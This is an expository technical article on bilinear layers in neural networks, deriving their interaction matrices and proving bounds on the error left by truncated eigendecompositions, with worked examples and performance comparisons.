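# Truncated eigendecompositions of bilinear layers: error bounds from the discarded eigenvalues

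## Bilinear layers and their interaction matrices

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that multiplies two linear maps of the same input element by element, then applies a linear output map. It can replace a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which each hidden unit applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the input. Multiplication is the bilinear layer's only nonlinear step, so each output is a quadratic polynomial in the input, and its coefficients fit in a symmetric matrix that can be computed from the weights. An eigendecomposition splits this matrix exactly into eigenvectors, each weighted by its eigenvalue. A truncated eigendecomposition keeps only the few eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues.

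Most of the interest in truncated eigendecompositions of bilinear layers comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers in this field usually run a network on a dataset and look for patterns in its activations, but those patterns may not hold on inputs unlike the dataset. An explanation derived from the weights alone could hold for every input, provided that whatever it leaves out is small. In a bilinear layer, the discarded eigenvalues measure how much is left out. Whether they are small enough in trained layers is a separate, mostly empirical question.

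### From a gate to a quadratic form

The starting point is the gated linear unit, or GLU, which Yann Dauphin and co-workers introduced in 2016. It computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), where x is the input vector with d entries, W and V are weight matrices with m rows each, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. An output matrix P then maps the m hidden values to the layer's output. The factor σ(Vx) works as a gate that scales each entry of Wx up or down. In the original unit σ is the sigmoid. With σ(z) = max(0, z) the layer goes by the name ReGLU, and with the smooth function σ(z) = z·sigmoid(z) by the name SwiGLU, which many current language models use. Deleting σ gives the bilinear layer:

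f(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Without bias terms, each branch is linear in x, so their product is quadratic. Doubling x multiplies the output by four, and x and −x give the same output. Each output is a weighted sum of products of two input features. Bias terms add linear and constant parts.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested the bilinear layer inside transformers and traced it through Dauphin's paper to a 2007 language model by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, made the case for studying it. He notes that an ordinary layer with the ReLU function max(0, z) can be written as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) is a vector of zeros and ones. Finding which entries of m(x) are one requires running the layer on x, so the formula doesn't help explain the computation. In a bilinear layer the corresponding vector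 is Wx or Vx, a linear function of the input, and the output is a sum over pairs of input features.

The breakup is easiest to see for one hidden unit. Let w and v be its rows in W and V. Its value is

(w·x)(v·x) = (xᵀw)(vᵀx) = xᵀ(w vᵀ)x

The entry of w vᵀ in row i and column j is wᵢvⱼ, the unit's weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. Stacking the matrices of all m hidden units gives a third-order tensor, an array with three indices, with entries bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ, where a numbers the units. Multiplying this tensor by P along its first index gives one d × d matrix for each output coordinate, and together these matrices determine the layer's output for any input.

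The tensor doesn't have to be stored in full, because the layer's weights are a compressed form of it. The weights give the tensor as a sum of m terms, each an outer product of three vectors. This form is called a canonical polyadic decomposition. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the tensor has about 134 million entries, while W, V and P together have about 3.1 million.

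### One symmetric matrix for each output direction

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl et al., 2026) notes that computing the smallest number of terms in such a sum is NP-hard for tensors, and that a best approximation with a fixed number of terms (two or more) may not exist. Matrices have neither problem, and fixing an output direction to read reduces the tensor to a matrix.

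Choose an output direction u, a vector in the layer's output space. In an image classifier u might be the vector that produces the score for the digit 3. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, used the direction for the word "swim" minus the average direction for nine other verbs, because the plain "swim" direction mostly picked up grammar that any verb shares. With c = Pᵀu, the output along u is

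u·f(x) = Σₐ cₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀMx, where M = Σₐ cₐ wₐvₐᵀ

M is generally not symmetric, but only its symmetric part matters. The value xᵀMx is a single number, so it equals its own transpose xᵀMᵀx, and therefore it also equals the average of the two. Define

Q = ½(M + Mᵀ)

The interaction matrix for the direction u is Q = ½(M + Mᵀ), the symmetric part of M. The antisymmetric part, ½(M − Mᵀ), contributes zero to the quadratic form, so xᵀQx = xᵀMx for every x and replacing M with Q introduces no error.

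Symmetrising also removes an ambiguity. One can recover every entry of Q from the layer's outputs alone, since

xᵀQy = ½((x + y)ᵀQ(x + y) − xᵀQx − yᵀQy)

so two layers that compute the same function along u have the same Q, however different their weights look. Swapping w and v in a unit, multiplying w by ten while dividing v by ten, or reordering the units leaves Q and its eigenvalues where they were.

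The spectral theorem now applies. It states that every real symmetric d × d matrix has d real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d and d eigenvectors q₁, …, q_d that have length one and are orthogonal to each other, with Q = Σᵢ λᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ. Substituting this into the quadratic form gives

u·f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)²

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) uses this decomposition throughout. It is exact when all d terms are kept. The squares (qᵢ·x)² add up to |x|², so the output is |x|² times a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with weights that depend on the direction of x.

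Every pair of inputs can interact in the original coordinates, but there are no cross terms in the eigenvector coordinates. Each eigenvector contributes to the output independently, and the sign of its eigenvalue determines whether it raises or lowers the output. The sign of the eigenvector itself doesn't matter, because the input's projection onto it is squared. If an eigenvector for images has a positive region and a negative region, an input that matches either region gets a large response, but an input that matches both gets a small one because the two cancel before squaring. Pearce and colleagues compare this to an exclusive-or.

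Each direction u has its own Q and its own eigenvectors. The eigenvectors for one direction are orthogonal to each other but usually overlap with those for another direction. Q depends linearly on u, so the matrix for the difference between two classes is the difference of their matrices. The eigenvalues of that matrix, however, are generally not the differences of the two classes' eigenvalues.

### The two eigenvalues of a hidden unit

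Consider a single unit with c = 1, so that Q = ½(w vᵀ + v wᵀ), and suppose neither w nor v is zero. Any vector orthogonal to both w and v goes to zero under Q, which leaves at most two nonzero eigenvalues. To find them, scale the weight vectors to length one, ŵ = w/|w| and v̂ = v/|v|, and write cos θ = ŵ·v̂. Applying Q to the sum ŵ + v̂ gives

Q(ŵ + v̂) = ½|w||v|(1 + cos θ)(ŵ + v̂)

so the sum is an eigenvector, and the same calculation for the difference ŵ − v̂ gives the factor ½|w||v|(cos θ − 1). Since |w||v|cos θ = w·v, the two eigenvalues are

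λ₊ = (w·v + |w||v|)/2 and λ₋ = (w·v − |w||v|)/2

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·v| ≤ |w||v|, so λ₊ is never negative and λ₋ is never positive. These signs reflect the identity ab = ¼((a + b)² − (a − b)²), which expresses any product as a difference of squares.

When w and v point the same way, λ₋ is zero and the unit is the square of a linear function. When they are orthogonal, the eigenvalues are ±|w||v|/2. Random directions in high dimension are close to orthogonal (in 512 dimensions the cosine is typically around 0.04 in magnitude), so a newly initialised unit has two eigenvalues of nearly equal size and opposite sign. Scaling a unit by a nonzero coefficient c multiplies both eigenvalues by c, so a negative c flips their signs.

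A layer with two inputs, two hidden units and P equal to the identity is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, unit A has w = (1, 0) and v = (3, 4), and unit B has w = (0, 1) and v = (−4, 3).

Reading off unit A alone means u = (1, 0). The output is x₁(3x₁ + 4x₂) = 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂. The matrix w vᵀ has rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), and symmetrising shares the 4 between the two off-diagonal places, so Q has rows (3, 2) and (2, 0). Its eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ − 4 = 0, which gives 4 and −1. The formula agrees: w·v = 3 and |w||v| = 5, and (3 ± 5)/2 is 4 or −1. The eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, so

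3x₁² + 4x₁x₂ = (4/5)(2x₁ + x₂)² − (1/5)(x₁ − 2x₂)²

At x = (1, 1) the layer computes 1 × 7 = 7, and the two terms on the right are 7.2 and −0.2. Keeping only the larger eigenvalue gives 7.2.

Unit B also has eigenvalues 4 and −1. With u = (1, 1), which adds the units, the cross terms cancel and the output is 3x₁² + 3x₂², so Q is three times the identity and both eigenvalues are 3. With u = (1, −1), the output is 3x₁² + 8x₁x₂ − 3x₂², Q has rows (3, 4) and (4, −3), and the eigenvalues are 5 and −5. The same two units therefore give three different spectra depending on u. Pooling the units' eigenvalues would not give the last two, so one has to form Q before decomposing it. In both of these cases the eigenvalues have equal magnitude, so dropping one eigenvector would lose as much as it keeps.

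If n hidden units have nonzero coefficients for u, then Q has at most n positive and at most n negative eigenvalues. This limits the spectrum when the layer is narrow or few units have nonzero coefficients for u. It doesn't constrain a typical transformer layer, which has several times as many hidden units as inputs. In the layer with 2,048 units and 512 inputs, all 512 eigenvalues can be nonzero, so if only a few are large, that is a result of training.

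### What the architecture costs in performance

Comparisons so far suggest that language models with bilinear layers perform slightly worse, with some exceptions, so the analysis above applies to networks that work reasonably well. A bilinear layer has three weight matrices instead of the usual two, which gives it more parameters at the same width. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg estimate the increase at about 33% across a whole transformer, so a fair comparison needs a smaller hidden layer in the bilinear model.

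Shazeer cut the hidden size from 3,072 to 2,048 and trained encoder-decoder transformers, with 12 layers on each side, to fill in missing stretches of web text from the C4 dataset. After 524,288 steps, held-out log-perplexity (average prediction loss, lower is better) was 1.677 for the ReLU model and 1.648 for the bilinear one. The original sigmoid GLU reached 1.663 and SwiGLU 1.636. Shorter runs, which he repeated four times, varied by 0.003 to 0.010, so the 0.029 gap between bilinear and ReLU is probably real, though the gap between bilinear and ReGLU in the table below is probably noise.

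Pearce and colleagues compared the gates in a 6-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, used a 4-layer model on the same dataset and small image classifiers. Losses can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
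|---|---|---|---|
| C4 gap filling, 12 + 12 layers | 1.648 | 1.645 | 1.636 |
| TinyStories, 6 layers, equal epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| TinyStories, 6 layers, equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| TinyStories, 4 layers | 1.9065 | 1.9021 | 1.9042 |
| Fashion-MNIST images, 2 layers | 0.5672 | 0.5322 | 0.3605 |

SwiGLU was more data-efficient on TinyStories, reaching the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. Bilinear steps ran faster, which closed the gap at equal training time, though Pearce and colleagues warn that better-optimised code for the other gates could reopen it. The gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, where the bilinear loss was more than 1.5 times SwiGLU's and accuracy was 84.6% against 86.8%. ReGLU did about as badly, at 84.2%, so the weakness is not unique to layers without a nonlinear gate. Abohwo and Mosen designed a new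 activation function in response to this deficit.

A model with SwiGLU layers can also be converted to a bilinear one. The general form of SwiGLU's function, z·sigmoid(βz), becomes z/2 when β = 0, so lowering β to zero during further training makes the layers bilinear. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. After 500 million tokens of web text, the bilinear version had a validation loss of 2.354, compared with 2.294 for the original model after 105 million tokens of the same text, by which point the original had stopped improving. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues lowered β gradually over 400 million tokens and found a gap of about 0.05. They caution that the conversion may change the model's knowledge and internal circuits in ways they cannot predict. An analysis of the converted model may therefore not apply to the original, which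 may well work differently.

A transformer has other nonlinear parts, chiefly attention, which lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. Logan Riggs replaced those too in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*. His bilinear attention multiplies two attention patterns entry by entry instead of using a softmax (an exponential followed by normalisation). He trained four models of about 500 million parameters, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU MLP with bilinear or softmax attention, and measured how many batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches and had about 10% more parameters because of the extra attention matrices.

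That figure assumes that both kinds of attention run equally fast per step, but in his code they did not, because softmax attention had a specialised GPU routine. Riggs's own range is from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax. At the size of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with roughly 120 million parameters, the bilinear variants did much worse. He attributes this to training settings that others had tuned for softmax at that size. He may be right, but he did not sweep those settings to check, and he has no scaling curve. None of these experiments goes beyond 1.1 billion parameters, so they leave open the question Sharkey raised in 2023 of whether bilinear layers stay competitive in much larger models.

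## How large the truncation error can be on unit-norm inputs

Pearce and colleagues suggest that explaining a network from its weights might offer better safety guarantees. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that an explanation covers, and measuring the weights it leaves out could make it possible to bound the layer's outputs. They present this only as a prospect, but for a single output direction the bound is exact and the proof is short.

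The only source of error is discarding eigenvectors, and anyone with the weights can compute the discarded eigenvalues. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues contrasted this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that reconstruct each activation vector from a small number of learned features and leave some of it unexplained.

Number the eigenvalues of Q by size, so that |λ₁| ≥ |λ₂| ≥ … ≥ |λ_d|. Truncation to rank k keeps Qₖ = Σ_{i≤k} λᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ and leaves out the matrix E = Q − Qₖ = Σ_{i>k} λᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ. The full output minus the truncated output is

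e(x) = xᵀEx = Σ_{i>k} λᵢ(qᵢ·x)²

When e(x) is positive, the truncated output is too low. All inputs below have length one; doubling an input's length would quadruple its error.

### The worst case is one eigenvalue

The squares (qᵢ·x)², summed over all d eigenvectors, add up to |x|² = 1. Therefore

|e(x)| ≤ Σ_{i>k} |λᵢ|(qᵢ·x)² ≤ |λₖ₊₁| Σ_{i>k} (qᵢ·x)² ≤ |λₖ₊₁|

The first step replaces each discarded eigenvalue with its absolute value, and the second replaces each of these with the largest, |λₖ₊₁|. The last step holds because the squared projections of x onto all the eigenvectors sum to one, so those onto the discarded eigenvectors sum to at most one. For x = qₖ₊₁, the projection onto qₖ₊₁ is one and the projection onto every other eigenvector is zero, so e(x) = λₖ₊₁ and the bound holds with equality. The worst-case error over all unit vectors is therefore exactly |λₖ₊₁|.

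The number of discarded eigenvalues doesn't affect the worst-case error. Dropping five hundred eigenvalues of size 0.01 gives the same worst-case error as dropping one, because the squared components of a unit-norm input along the eigenvectors sum to 1, so the discarded terms average instead of adding up. The size of the smallest eigenvalue kept, |λₖ|, is therefore also a valid bound, so someone who has computed only the top ten eigenvalues knows that the worst-case error is at most the size of the tenth.

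On unit vectors, e(x) is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of E, which are the discarded eigenvalues together with a zero for each eigenvector kept. So if at least one eigenvector is kept, e(x) ranges from the most negative discarded eigenvalue (or zero, if none is negative) to the largest positive one (or zero, if none is positive). Every value in between occurs, because e(x) changes continuously as x rotates from one eigenvector to another. If all the discarded eigenvalues are positive, the truncated output never exceeds the true output. To bound the true output from above, it is enough to add the largest positive discarded eigenvalue to the truncated output, because the negative ones can only lower the true output.

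For example, if a layer has five inputs and an output direction with eigenvalues 4, −3, 1, −0.5 and 0.5, keeping the eigenvectors for 4 and −3 leaves a spectral tail of 1, −0.5 and 0.5. The error on unit-norm inputs then lies between −0.5 and 1. It reaches 1 at q₃, where the full output is 1 and the truncated output is 0 because q₃ is orthogonal to both kept eigenvectors.

### Bounds from the discarded mass

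It is tempting to measure what a truncation loses by adding up everything it discards. There are two common ways to do this, the tail sum Σ_{i>k} |λᵢ| and the tail energy Σ_{i>k} λᵢ², and both can go by the name of discarded eigenvalue mass. Both give valid bounds on the worst-case error, since

|λₖ₊₁| ≤ √(Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²) ≤ Σ_{i>k} |λᵢ|

The left inequality holds because λₖ₊₁² is one of the non-negative terms under the root. The right one holds because the square of the tail sum equals the tail energy plus twice the sum of the non-negative products |λᵢ||λⱼ| over all pairs of discarded eigenvalues.

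In the example, the worst-case error is the largest discarded eigenvalue, 1. The square root of the tail energy is √1.5 ≈ 1.22, and the tail sum is 2, twice the worst case. The three numbers agree only when at most one discarded eigenvalue is nonzero, and they are furthest apart when all the discarded eigenvalues are the same size. With n discarded eigenvalues of equal size, the energy bound is √n times too large and the sum is n times too large. For a layer with 512 inputs and two eigenvectors kept, these factors are about 23 and 510.

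A large discarded mass therefore doesn't show that the truncation error is large on even one unit-norm input, though a small mass does show that the error is small on all of them.

Why use the looser bounds at all? One reason is that the tail energy requires no information about the tail. The sum of the squared entries of a symmetric matrix equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so

tail energy = (sum of squared entries of Q) − (λ₁² + … + λₖ²)

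and the k kept eigenvalues are enough. The other way to avoid a full eigendecomposition is to estimate λₖ₊₁ directly. The survey Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, recommends a method of this kind, the power method from a random starting vector, for the top eigenvalue of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The power method multiplies a vector by the matrix again and again until it settles on the dominant eigenvector. One could run it on E. But |Ez| for a unit vector z is never more than |λₖ₊₁|, so a run that stops early gives a number that is too small, which is the wrong direction for a guarantee. The tail energy errs on the safe side. For one matrix of a few thousand rows this hardly matters, since a full eigendecomposition is cheap. The tail energy earns its place mainly because it governs the average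 error, as shown below, and because truncations of multi-layer networks control it more easily than the largest discarded eigenvalue.

### No symmetric matrix of the same rank does better

Pearce and colleagues state that the top eigenvectors by eigenvalue magnitude give the best approximation to Q at a given rank, so no other choice of k directions would give a smaller error. This is the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. Erhard Schmidt proved an early version for integral operators in 1907, Carl Eckart and Gale Young rediscovered it for matrices in 1936, and Leon Mirsky extended it in 1960 to every unitarily invariant norm, meaning every measure of a matrix's size that rotations leave unchanged. For a symmetric matrix, these norms include the largest absolute eigenvalue, the root of the summed squares of the eigenvalues, and the sum of their absolute values. Truncation therefore minimizes the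 largest discarded eigenvalue, the tail energy and the tail sum at the same time.

For the worst-case error the proof takes one counting argument. Let B be any symmetric matrix of rank at most k. The vectors that B sends to zero form a space of dimension at least d − k. The span of q₁, …, qₖ₊₁ has dimension k + 1. These dimensions add up to more than d, so the two spaces share a unit vector z. Since Bz = 0,

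|(Q − B)z|² = |Qz|² = Σ_{i≤k+1} λᵢ²(qᵢ·z)² ≥ λₖ₊₁²

A symmetric matrix can't stretch a unit vector by more than its largest absolute eigenvalue. So Q − B has an eigenvalue of size at least |λₖ₊₁|, and on the matching eigenvector B gives an output that is wrong by at least that much. (The vector z itself need not be a bad input. When the eigenvalues have mixed signs, zᵀQz can be zero even though Qz is long.)

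The theorem allows other matrices of the same rank to match the truncation's worst-case error. In the example, replacing the kept eigenvalue 4 with any other number from 3 to 5 leaves that error at 1, because the new error along q₁ is no larger than the one along q₃. However, any such change increases the tail energy.

The same mathematics appears in physics. Verma, Mahalingam and colleagues (2026), in *Cell Natural Orbitals in Interacting Topological Bands*, study a matrix of overlaps between electron states in a crystal. They keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which correspond to orbitals confined to one cell of the crystal, and show that the squared error summed over the matrix entries equals the tail energy exactly. Their matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so they can ignore signs. An interaction matrix usually has eigenvalues of both signs, so the word "symmetric" in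 the theorem matters when the quantity of interest is the output.

The function x₁² − x₂² has an interaction matrix Q with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so every symmetric rank-one approximation is off by at least 1 on some unit input. But x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), so a single hidden unit with w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) computes it exactly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because that unit's rank-one matrix w vᵀ is not symmetric, and Q is only its symmetric part.

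A hidden unit can thus replace two eigenvectors with eigenvalues of opposite sign. In the example, a unit with w·v = 1 and |w||v| = 7 has eigenvalues (1 ± 7)/2, which are 4 and −3, so one unit reproduces the whole truncated output. A second unit could reproduce the eigenvalues 1 and −0.5, leaving a worst-case error of 0.5. This reduces the number of units but not how many numbers there are to store or inspect, since each unit has two weight vectors.

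### Adding one constant

A rank-k matrix is not the only kind of short description. Suppose that, besides the k kept eigenvectors, one adds a constant c times the squared length of the part of x that lies in the discarded subspace. The error is then

Σ_{i>k} (λᵢ − c)(qᵢ·x)²

so the constant shifts every discarded eigenvalue by the same amount. The best c for the worst case is the midpoint between the highest and the lowest discarded eigenvalue, and the worst-case error falls to half the distance between them. In the example the discarded eigenvalues run from −0.5 to 1, the midpoint is 0.25, and the shifted values are 0.75, −0.75 and 0.25. The worst case drops from 1 to 0.75.

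Using this description doesn't require the discarded eigenvectors. On a unit vector, the squared length in the discarded subspace is one minus the squared length along the kept eigenvectors, so the approximate output is

c + Σ_{i≤k} (λᵢ − c)(qᵢ·x)²

In the example this is 0.25 + 3.75(q₁·x)² − 3.25(q₂·x)², which needs one more number than the plain truncation. The corresponding matrix has full rank, so the result does not contradict Eckart–Young–Mirsky.

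The constant reduces the worst-case error more when the discarded eigenvalues are less balanced around zero. If the largest and smallest are 1 and −1, the constant doesn't reduce the error. If the interaction matrix is three times the identity, as for the sum of the two units worked through earlier, truncating to one eigenvector without a constant gives an error of 3 on some unit vector, while the constant 3 alone is exact on all of them.

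If the approximation can include a constant c, the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues may not be the best ones to keep. For example, if the eigenvalues are 10, 9, 9, 9 and 0 and we keep one eigenvector, plain truncation keeps the one with eigenvalue 10 and has a worst-case error of 9. Adding the best constant, 4.5, reduces the error to 4.5. Keeping the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 instead, with c = 9.5, reduces it to 0.5, because the output is nearly the same for every unit input except those close to that eigenvector's direction. In general, the best approximation for a given c comes from truncating Q − cI, where I is the identity matrix, which means keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are furthest from c.

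### The error on a random input

The worst-case input is an eigenvector of the discarded part, and ordinary inputs may be very different from it. A unit vector drawn uniformly at random is a simple stand-in for an ordinary input. Real activations are not distributed this way, but the calculation shows how far apart the average and worst-case errors can be in high dimension.

Write yᵢ = qᵢ·x. The squares y₁², …, y_d² add up to one, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The mean error is then

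mean of e(x) = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)/d = tr(E)/d

where tr(E), the trace, is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues with their signs. Positive and negative ones cancel here, which they don't in the tail sum.

The variance needs the averages of yᵢ⁴ and of yᵢ²yⱼ². These are easiest to get from a vector g of d independent standard normal numbers. Its direction is uniformly random and independent of its length, so its components along the eigenvectors are gᵢ = |g|yᵢ. For standard normal numbers, gᵢ⁴ averages 3 and gᵢ²gⱼ² averages 1 when i and j differ. Summing over all pairs, |g|⁴ averages 3d + d(d − 1) = d(d + 2). Dividing,

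mean of yᵢ⁴ = 3/(d(d + 2)) and mean of yᵢ²yⱼ² = 1/(d(d + 2))

Expanding the square of e(x) and inserting these values gives

mean of e(x)² = (2T + tr(E)²)/(d(d + 2))

where T is the tail energy. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves

variance of e(x) = (2/(d(d + 2))) · (T − tr(E)²/d)

Epperly and colleagues give an equivalent formula for vectors of length √d, where the variance is d² times larger. They use it to judge how accurately the average of xᵀAx over random vectors x estimates the trace of A. The quantity in brackets is the spread of the eigenvalues of E around their mean, so when the tail has many nearly equal eigenvalues, the error barely changes from one input to the next.

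For the example with d = 5, the trace is 1 and the tail energy is 1.5. The error on a random unit vector has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.27, against a worst case of 1. The typical and worst-case errors aren't very far apart in five dimensions, but the gap widens with dimension because a random unit vector spreads its squared length over all directions.

The distribution of xᵀAx over random real unit vectors is called the real shadow of A. *Restricted numerical shadow and geometry of quantum entanglement* (2012) derives it for the matrix with eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1, and *Real numerical shadow and generalized B-splines* (2014) characterises it for all real symmetric matrices. Both use the fact that the squares yᵢ² follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for random proportions that add up to one. *On the volume of the set of mixed entangled states II* proves this in terms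 of random orthogonal matrices. For the 3×3 matrix with eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1, the shadow runs from −1 to 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.52. Padding that matrix with zeros to 512 rows leaves the range unchanged but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.0039.

With 512 inputs and a top eigenvalue of 1, the top eigenvector contributes (q₁·x)² to the output. On unit inputs this can be as large as 1, but it averages 1/512, or about 0.002, when the input is random. A theorem in *Variance Reduction for Matrix Computations with Applications to Gaussian Processes* (Mathur, Moka and Botev, 2021) gives the variance of a product of two projections of a random unit vector. When both projections are onto q₁, the standard deviation is about 0.0028.

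Worst-case errors are hard to find by sampling because so few unit vectors lie close to any given direction. In 512 dimensions, fewer than one random unit vector in 10⁷⁸ has more than half of its squared length along a given direction. If only one discarded eigenvalue is nonzero, testing any feasible number of random inputs would give errors well below half of the worst case. The eigendecomposition gives the worst input directly, as the eigenvector for that eigenvalue.

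Sets of discarded eigenvalues with the same worst-case error can have quite different typical errors. The table compares three sets of 511 discarded eigenvalues for d = 512, where the one kept eigenvector has eigenvalue 1.

| Discarded eigenvalues | Worst-case error | Root of tail energy | Tail sum | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.01, the rest zero | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
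| 256 of 0.01, 255 of −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.226 | 5.11 | 0.00002 | 0.00062 |
| 511 of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.226 | 5.11 | 0.00998 | 0.00003 |

The mixed-sign and all-positive tails have the same largest eigenvalue, energy and tail sum, but the typical error is about 16 times larger for the all-positive tail because its terms don't cancel. With the all-positive tail, almost every input has nearly the worst-case error, and adding a constant of 0.01 removes the error entirely.

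The tail energy does limit the typical error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, tr(E)² is at most (d − k)T, and putting this into the formula for the mean of e(x)² gives

root-mean-square error ≤ √(T/d)

For the all-positive tail, the right-hand side is 0.226/22.6 ≈ 0.01, so the bound is nearly sharp. If the discarded eigenvalues sum to zero, the root-mean-square error is √(2T/(d(d + 2))), or roughly 1.4√T/d. For d = 512, this is about 16 times smaller than the bound.

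Truncation is not always the best rank-k approximation for this average error, because changing a kept eigenvalue can offset the discarded ones in the trace term. With 511 discarded eigenvalues of 0.01, raising the kept eigenvalue from 1 to about 2.7 cuts the mean squared error by a third, but it also raises the worst-case error from 0.01 to 1.7, on the input q₁. Adding a constant is a better correction. The average of the discarded eigenvalues minimises the mean squared error, and the midpoint minimises the worst-case error. In the five-dimensional example, these constants are 0.33 and 0.25.

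### Absolute and relative error

The bounds so far are absolute, so whether an error of 0.01 is small depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with the full output on the same input is not useful. On the input qₖ₊₁, the full output is λₖ₊₁ and the truncated output is zero, so the relative error is 100% however small λₖ₊₁ is, as long as it is nonzero. The same happens for any truncation that drops a nonzero eigenvalue, so this comparison can't separate good truncations from bad ones.

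With eigenvalues of mixed sign, the relative error can be infinite. In the five-dimensional example, the unit input ½q₂ + (√3/2)q₃ has a full output of −3/4 + 3/4 = 0, but the truncated output is −3/4. This can't happen if all eigenvalues are non-negative, because the truncated output then always lies between zero and the full output.

Such failures can be unavoidable at particular inputs, as in the electron states that Verma and colleagues study. Their main case is twisted bilayer graphene, two sheets of carbon rotated against each other by about one degree. The eigenvalues there decay exponentially, but at one momentum the electron state has no overlap with the leading orbital. They show that topology forces such a zero to exist somewhere in bands with a nonzero Chern number, a whole number that describes how the states wind. A description with one orbital therefore represents the state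 at that momentum by a zero vector, however large the leading eigenvalue is, and adding a second orbital fixes this.

A more useful comparison is with the largest output the layer can produce on a unit input, which is |λ₁|. The ratio |λₖ₊₁|/|λ₁| is then the worst-case error as a share of the maximum output. It is 1/4 in the five-dimensional example and 1% for all three tails in the table. But only inputs closely aligned with q₁ produce outputs near the maximum, and a random input in 512 dimensions is far from aligned. The top component typically contributes about 0.002 on such an input, so a discarded eigenvalue of 0.01 can cause an error five times the size of that contribution.

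The typical error, measured as the root-mean-square over random unit inputs, is 1% of the typical output for the tail with one nonzero eigenvalue, 18% for the tail with mixed signs, and 82% for the all-positive tail. When the eigenvalues of Q and the discarded eigenvalues each sum to about zero, the dimension cancels and this ratio is the square root of the tail's share of the total energy. The tail energy therefore gives roughly the right typical error in this case, although it bounds the worst-case error only loosely. For example, discarding 1% of the energy gives a typical relative error of about 10%, but the worst-case error still depends on whether that 1% is in one eigenvalue or spread over hundreds.

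## Inputs of other lengths, with biases, or drawn from data

The error e(x) is quadratic in x, so its value at an input of length r is r² times its value at the unit vector in the same direction. The worst-case error over unit vectors is |λₖ₊₁|, so over all inputs of length at most r it is r²|λₖ₊₁|.

The bound scales with r². Pearce and colleagues put the norm of an average handwritten digit at about 0.3, and report that adding noise of norm 1 leaves the digit distorted but still recognisable. Random noise is nearly orthogonal to the digit, so the squared lengths add to about 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, and a bound that covers the noisy digits is about 12 times weaker than one that covers only the clean ones. The 0.3 is probably a root mean square over the 784 pixels, because the Euclidean length of these digits is around 9 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. If so, r² for a clean digit is about 70, not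 0.09.

### Normalisation layers

Most current language models normalise the input to each MLP. RMSNorm, a common choice, divides x by the root mean square of its entries, which gives every input the length √d. The worst-case error is then d|λₖ₊₁|. For d = 512, a largest discarded eigenvalue of 0.01 allows an error of 5.12. The largest possible output grows by the same factor, so the ratio of worst-case error to largest output is still |λₖ₊₁|/|λ₁|.

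Normalisation also removes the condition on length. As a function of the activation x before RMSNorm, the error is

d · xᵀEx / |x|²

and it never exceeds d|λₖ₊₁| for any nonzero x, however long.

The same argument applies to RMSNorm with learned gains and to LayerNorm, but with a different matrix. RMSNorm usually multiplies each normalised entry by a learned gain, so the relevant eigenvalues are those of GEG, where G is the diagonal matrix of gains. LayerNorm, an older variant, first subtracts the average of the entries, so no normalised input has a component along the all-ones vector. Projecting that vector out of E cannot raise the worst-case error and may lower it.

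RMSNorm is not a polynomial, which makes it harder to analyse a whole network through its weights. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that instead divides the activation at every position by the root mean square of the first position's activation. This keeps the rest of the model polynomial, but it fixes only the length of the first position's activation. Activations at other positions can have any length, so a bound there needs a separate limit on r.

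### Biases

A bias adds a learned constant to each branch of the layer. With biases s and t, one hidden unit computes

(w·x + s)(v·x + t) = (w·x)(v·x) + (t w + s v)·x + st

Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not hurt performance. The exception was a model that classified whether an image resembled a particular target digit or its negative. Its bias supplied the decision threshold, and versions without a bias learned quadratic patterns that did not generalise.

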